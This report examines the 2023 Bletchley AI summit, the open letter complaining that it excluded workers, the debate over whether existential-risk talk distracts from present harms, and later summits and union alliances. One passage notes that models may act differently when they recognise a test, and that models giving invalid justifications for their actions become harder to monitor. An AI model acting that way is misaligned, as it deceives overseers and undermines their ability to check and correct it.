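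The word "frontier" can exclude a subject without anyone arguing that it should be excluded, as happened with the fraud software that Uber used on its drivers. The term is still in use despite the criticism. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, although its definition now includes agents and robots built on the most capable models.

The government denied that leaving a subject off the agenda meant neglecting it. In October 2023, Frances O'Grady asked a parliamentary question about hiring and firing by AI, intrusive surveillance and discrimination, and whether Britain would adopt protections like those in the EU's AI Act. The minister, Camrose, replied that the government took such risks "extremely seriously" (O'Grady and Camrose, 2023, *Employment*). He cited five principles for regulators from a March 2023 white paper, existing equality, human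 rights and data protection law, and the employment tribunals. Ministers would consider later whether to do more.

Workers therefore got neither a session at the summit nor a promise of new legislation. But ministers had already decided against legislation in the white paper, which appeared two months before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so concern about extinction is unlikely to explain their decision. The signatories could reply that a summit on catastrophic risks made the decision easier to defend. That is plausible, but Camrose's answer doesn't prove it.

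The American vice president, Kamala Harris, rejected the choice between the two kinds of risk in a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons profound threats that demanded global action. She then described a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

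Harris used "existential" for threats to one person's life, though the term normally refers to the fate of humanity. Her examples don't show that the two kinds of harm are equally large, but they show why someone facing the personal kind may find it insulting that it is usually ranked lower.

Harris's list of policies is better evidence against the distraction argument, because it shows that at least one government that took catastrophic risks seriously was also working on present harms. Earlier that week, President Biden had issued a directive on AI. Harris said that developers would have to submit safety test results to the government, and that the administration would set up a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. Ten philanthropic foundations had also committed $200 million to causes that included workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

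Many people applauded Harris for raising current harms in her speech, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, complained that she had still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, objected instead to broadening the term "AI safety". In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, he called putting existential risk and the diversity of generated images under one heading a "purposeful confusion of terms". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, supports the broad definition, arguing that people should judge any effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, whether it concerns bias or catastrophe.

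People who make the distraction argument also disagree about what is being neglected. A House of Lords committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term security risks it had in mind included cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, but not dismissal by algorithm. Cyberattacks were on the Bletchley agenda. The article argues that neither side of the debate describes AI's harms in the Global South particularly well.

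### The experiments

The distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least part of it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

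Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction argument were right about the public, people who had read about extinction should have rated present harms as less serious.

| Study (2024) | Participants | Change in ratings of present harms after headlines about existential risk |
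|---|---|---|
| 1, February | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| 2, May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on ten-point scales |
| 3, June | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 on a five-point scale; impact up 0.11 and likelihood up 0.07 on ten-point scales |

Only the first of these changes remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and it was the opposite of what distraction would produce. The fall in perceived impact in the second study, the only result that favours the distraction argument, came very close to the usual significance threshold but did not recur in the larger third study.

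The headlines did make participants think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. Even so, participants consistently considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. On average, they expected both to have about the same impact.

Hoes stated the result carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post defending attention to existential risk, goes further, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

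The experiments can't support such a broad conclusion. They measured what people worry about after reading five headlines, whereas the letter was about agendas, seats and, for some signatories, laws. Readers can take on a second worry without giving up the first, but a summit with four sessions on risk has to drop a subject or run longer to add one, and parliaments and ministries have similar limits. To study this kind of displacement, researchers would need to track ministers' time, budgets and bills over several years.

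The International AI Safety Report is one small example of a narrowing agenda. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on frontier risks, partly because a United Nations panel was going to consider the broader ones. They kept a chapter on work, which found no effect on overall employment so far but some signs of falling demand for young workers in exposed occupations. It covers automation but not software that monitors or dismisses people. Whether the narrower scope pushes present harms aside or sensibly divides the work depends on what the UN panel does.

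Public opinion may favour the letter's signatories. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Some critics of extinction warnings no longer treat present and future harms as a strict choice. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that they took long-term risks seriously but thought extreme predictions weakened efforts to govern AI.

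### Preparing for later dangers

The third claim, that work on present harms lays the foundations for managing future ones, has received less attention than the other two. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh defended a version of it in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, published four years before the summit. They argued that immediate problems such as privacy and bias are connected to the risks of much more capable systems, and that researchers working on one have good reasons to care about the other.

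Human oversight is probably the best example of such a connection. The Amsterdam judges weren't convinced that Uber's employees had meaningfully reviewed the software's fraud alerts. Plans for controlling advanced AI also rely on people who check what a system does and can stop it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with help from AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An employer or regulator who worked out how to make human review of dismissals effective would learn something useful about supervising more powerful systems.

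Experience inspecting hiring software could also help with getting information from developers of advanced AI and with testing their systems. These developers have commercial reasons to withhold important facts, and pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a system will do in use.

Other parts of the work have little in common. Software that screens job applicants may discriminate, but it doesn't usually behave differently because it has recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues warned that models could become harder to monitor when they give invalid justifications for their actions. Researchers are trying to deal with such problems by examining models' internal workings and using some AI systems to oversee others, and employment tribunal cases would give them little experience of either. The July 2026 incident came to light in a test at an institute the government had created to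 test frontier models, and a regulator responsible for discrimination or data protection would have had no reason to run that test.

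## What became of the letter's demands after 2023?

Some later summits gave unions and campaigners more of a hearing, but none appears to have given them the "equal seat at the table" the letter demanded. British ministers kept consulting unions without promising them a part in decisions, and the TUC's draft bill on AI at work did not become law. Alliances changed more than policy did. By 2026, the technology arm of one large signatory and many groups similar to the other signatories were campaigning with people who fear that AI could end humanity. There is little evidence that the letter caused any of this.

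### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and the UK jointly hosted the second summit in May 2024. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes a format almost identical to Bletchley's, with one day for ministers from the same governments and a virtual meeting for the same small group of leaders. The main result was voluntary safety commitments from companies in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China. The organisers gave more time to the benefits of AI but don't appear to have given unions any formal role.

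France changed the format for the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025. It dropped "safety" from the name, calling the event the AI Action Summit, and expected more than 90 countries to attend. The organisers set up open working groups and consulted more than 10,000 members of the public online. Union representatives spoke in a separate track on the future of work. In their final statement, about 60 governments said that AI should help improve working conditions and "social dialogue", the usual term for negotiation between unions, employers and governments.

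This was much closer to what the letter's signatories wanted than anything at Bletchley. But governments still wrote the statement, and Britain and the United States refused to sign it. The British government complained that it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

The letter probably had little influence on the French agenda. Velasco and colleagues found that the focus of each summit largely followed the host's national priorities. The coordinators' *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* is good evidence that the letter reached the public, but no organiser of a later summit appears to have said that it influenced their plans.

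India broadened the agenda again for the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It divided the preparatory work among seven themes. One was "Safe and Trusted AI", and others covered workers' skills, social inclusion and access to computing power. These themes made some of the letter's subjects easier to raise in New Delhi than at Bletchley. They don't show how much influence unions or affected communities had, because a government can discuss workers without letting their representatives help write the conclusions.

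### The cost of a wider agenda

People who worried about frontier risks thought the summits were losing their purpose. After the Paris summit, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity" because it had given too little attention to the security risks of rapidly improving systems. The letter's signatories had used the same phrase about Bletchley for almost the opposite reason.

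Velasco and colleagues gave a fuller version of the objection before the Paris summit. They thought a broad agenda could shift attention from the few developers of the most advanced systems to a much larger group of technology companies. Governments might also get drawn into older disputes, such as how to regulate social media, and find it harder to agree. No other international forum concentrated on the most capable systems, so if the summits stopped doing so, no forum would.

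It isn't clear that workers' rights were what displaced safety, however. Investment and national rivalry drew at least as much attention in Paris as the future of work did. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, used the summit to promote €109 billion of investment in AI in France, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

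The same paper discusses the choice between a small meeting and a representative one. A small group can reach agreements more easily, but outsiders may not accept its right to decide. People are more likely to regard a meeting open to every country as fair and representative, but it may produce only weak compromises.

Velasco and colleagues proposed two tracks. The first, on the governance of advanced AI, would have perhaps sixteen members, including the United States, China and the European Union, and the leading AI companies would take part at least as observers. Any political declarations would come mainly from this track. The second, on how AI could serve the public interest, would be open to more countries and a wider range of views.

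This is a reasonable way to keep a negotiation manageable, but it would make permanent the arrangement the letter complained about. Companies would sit with governments when agreements were made, while unions and community groups would presumably be placed in the second track. The paper has 30 authors, including two from Google DeepMind and several from organisations that study advanced AI, but none from a union.

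The argument for a small meeting is also mainly about how many governments have to agree. A union representative without a veto would not make agreement much harder. On the second day at Bletchley, the leaders and companies settled the testing agreement even with a few civil-society guests present.

Meetings open to all countries have not satisfied campaigners either. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) then set out recommendations from five coalitions of civil-society groups for making later dialogues more inclusive and effective.

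### Consultation in Britain

Connected by Data ran its own exercise in public representation, the People's Panel on AI, in the week of the Bletchley summit. Eleven members of the public, chosen by lottery, followed the AI Fringe and recommended, among other things, training and support for people whose work AI would change. The panel showed, on a small scale, that people with no technical background could follow the debate and agree on proposals within days. But ministers had not commissioned it and had no duty to respond. Connected by Data must also have recruited the members before 30 October, so the panel did not result from the letter.

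The TUC concentrated on legislation. In April 2024 it published a draft Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill, which employment lawyers wrote with help from an advisory committee that included MPs, Connected by Data and the industry association techUK. The bill would have required employers to assess the risks of AI systems that make important decisions about staff, and to consult workers and unions before using them. It would have let workers demand an explanation and a human review of such decisions, and given them new protection against unfair dismissal by AI.

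The draft supplied much of the detail missing from the letter. It directly addressed dismissal "by algorithm" and gave unions a definite role before an employer installs a system, when they have the best chance of changing it.

Sunak's government did not adopt the bill before losing the July 2024 election. Labour's main employment law, the Employment Rights Act 2025, strengthened workers' and unions' rights in other ways but left out the TUC's rules on AI. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allowed organisations to make fully automated decisions about people in more circumstances. Open Rights Group had campaigned against this change. Organisations must still let people contest important decisions and ask for human intervention. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias, which Sunak had included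 in its work.

On 9 December 2025 an MP asked whether the technology department would hold a summit with technology companies and trade unions to discuss the effect of AI, including superintelligence, on jobs, the economy and society. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not commit to a summit or rule one out. He replied that the government "routinely brings together departments, industry, academics, and trade unions", including at roundtables in his department, according to Parallel Parliament.

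Narayan's answer was warmer than the one Frances O'Grady had received before Bletchley, when the minister said that workers' rights were not the summit's focus. Narayan treated talks with unions as a normal part of policy on AI and work, but he didn't give an example of a decision that those talks had changed. The letter's signatories had asked for much more than this kind of consultation.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain planned to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

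Burnham's main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction. The principle of human oversight could also help workers who want a person to review an automated dismissal, but only if the negotiators apply it to ordinary workplace software. Earlier G20 presidencies have consulted Labour 20, a group of union federations, so the TUC would have an established way into the talks if Burnham's government continues the practice.

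### The Dublin summit

In 2026 Irish unions made almost the same complaint about a summit in Dublin, which was not part of the series that began at Bletchley, as British unions had made about Bletchley itself. The Irish government scheduled the summit for 14 October and presented it as a centrepiece of its six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union. A few days beforehand, Carolan (2026) reported in *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* that the organisers expected about 1,500 people, all by invitation, and had not published the guest list.

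The published agenda had 45 speaking slots. Company executives and business groups had 37 of them. Three European commissioners, the Irish prime minister and three other Irish ministers had seven, and a trade unionist had one. No speaker was an academic or came from a civil-society organisation. A panel on health care had speakers from three pharmaceutical companies and an Irish firm that uses AI to discover peptides, but none from a patients' group or health authority.

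The organisers added the trade unionist late, after Irish unions complained publicly in July that workers had no representation at the summit, even on a planned panel about AI in the workplace. The speaker, from the Communications Workers' Union, had to share a ten-minute slot with Technology Ireland, an employers' group, which left the union about five minutes. The late addition is better evidence that public criticism can get a union onto a programme than anything that followed the 2023 letter. The Irish unions complained three months before their summit, whereas the letter appeared two days before Bletchley.

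The Communications Workers' Union also organised a two-day Workers' AI Counter Summit. Article 19, which had signed the 2023 letter, was among the groups on the programme. John Bohan, an organiser, told Carolan that debates about AI were "massively one-sided in favor of corporate interests".

Ireland was then chairing the final negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to European technology law. The package would amend the GDPR, which the Uber drivers had used in Amsterdam. Companies with a commercial interest in the result therefore shared a programme with commissioners and ministers while the negotiations continued. A count of speaking slots can't show whether the companies influenced the negotiations, and it isn't directly comparable with the Bletchley participant list.

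Dublin is still a useful comparison because its agenda was so different. The programme was mostly about business uses of AI, yet unions had to ask for a place and other campaigners had none. Governments evidently can exclude these groups without being preoccupied with extinction. The letter's signatories complained about a closed event and a fixation on existential risk in the same sentence, which could suggest that one led to the other. But governments may just want to please companies that employ many people and pay a lot of tax. Carolan notes that Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40 per cent of Ireland's corporate tax in 2025.

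### Unions and campaigners against extinction

In 2023 the letter's signatories had treated existential risk mainly as an issue that competed with theirs for attention. In March 2026 several American union bodies endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose first theme is human control of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, announced the declaration. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, explains that a coalition wrote the declaration's 33 principles in a series of workshops and ratified them in New Orleans.

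The declaration's union endorsers were the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors. Other endorsers included conservative religious groups, the Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

The reasons include existential risk, present harms and corporate power. The endorsers wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. They demanded protection for children and tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts. They also wrote that AI companies must not have "undue influence over rules that govern them", which is very close to the letter's complaint about corporations that "now seek to shape the rules".

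However, the declaration mostly covers different present harms from the letter. The declaration's introduction warns that AI could replace people in most jobs, but none of the 33 principles deals specifically with dismissal by software, biased lending, facial recognition or predictive policing. The closest match is a principle against monopolies that "stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship".

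Few organisations signed both the letter and the declaration. The AFL-CIO signed the letter, and its Tech Institute endorsed the declaration. By May 2026 the letter's three coordinators had not endorsed the declaration as organisations, and neither had Amnesty International, Mozilla or the AI Now Institute. The declaration is therefore evidence of a new alliance in the United States, but it doesn't show that the 2023 coalition as a whole had changed its mind.

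The American unions may not have changed their priorities much either. The AFL-CIO's announcement of its Workers First Initiative on AI wrote of "corporate greed" and of politicians who wanted to shield the industry from liability, and the interim director of its Tech Institute called for putting workers' voices at the centre of policy. The Future of Life Institute has also supported the unions' causes, joining the AFL-CIO in signing a letter to Congress, published by the Economic Policy Institute, about the well-being of workers and communities. The two sides can support the same rules for companies without agreeing on which danger is worst.

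Some digital-rights campaigners now accept warnings from companies they don't trust. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI developers had called for a pause, Evan Greer called them "self-interested billionaires" in Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). But Greer thought people should believe their warnings that the technology was dangerous, and wanted strict regulation to address past and future harm. Three years earlier, Abby Burke of Open Rights Group had suspected companies of using theoretical dangers to avoid discussing real ones.

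On 29 September more than 60 civil-society organisations and experts went further and called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group that signed the call, includes the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

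These signatories also gave all three reasons. They attributed the warning of an "existential threat to humanity" to experts, but wrote in their own voice that AI was already enabling mass fraud, extending surveillance, eliminating entry-level jobs and concentrating power and wealth. They objected that a few private companies were deciding how much danger the public should accept.

They wanted governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier models and to begin negotiating a binding treaty. The moratorium would last until governments and companies had met five conditions:

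- independent assessors certify models against international standards on safety and human rights, and check that people can contain them and shut them down
- companies disclose serious incidents, failed tests and their spending on safety
- companies identify and prevent harm to people and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for executives as well as firms
- governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control
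- governments strictly limit the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

The first condition would put human rights and catastrophic risk under the same inspection system. The letter's signatories had linked work on the two but had not proposed an institution to do both.

The moratorium would be difficult to apply. Its supporters defined frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous" models that could cause severe or widespread harm, whereas the British government had defined it by capability. Many products already on sale might meet the supporters' definition, and a regulator would have to decide how much harm, and to how many people, counted as severe or widespread.

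It is uncertain how many of the 2023 signatories joined the call. Media Rights Agenda wrote that it had joined other members of IFEX, an international network for freedom of expression, in the call. Article 19 is also a member, but that doesn't prove it signed. The campaigners said they were acting because developers themselves had begun to accept that they needed to slow down, a more recent reason than the Bletchley letter.
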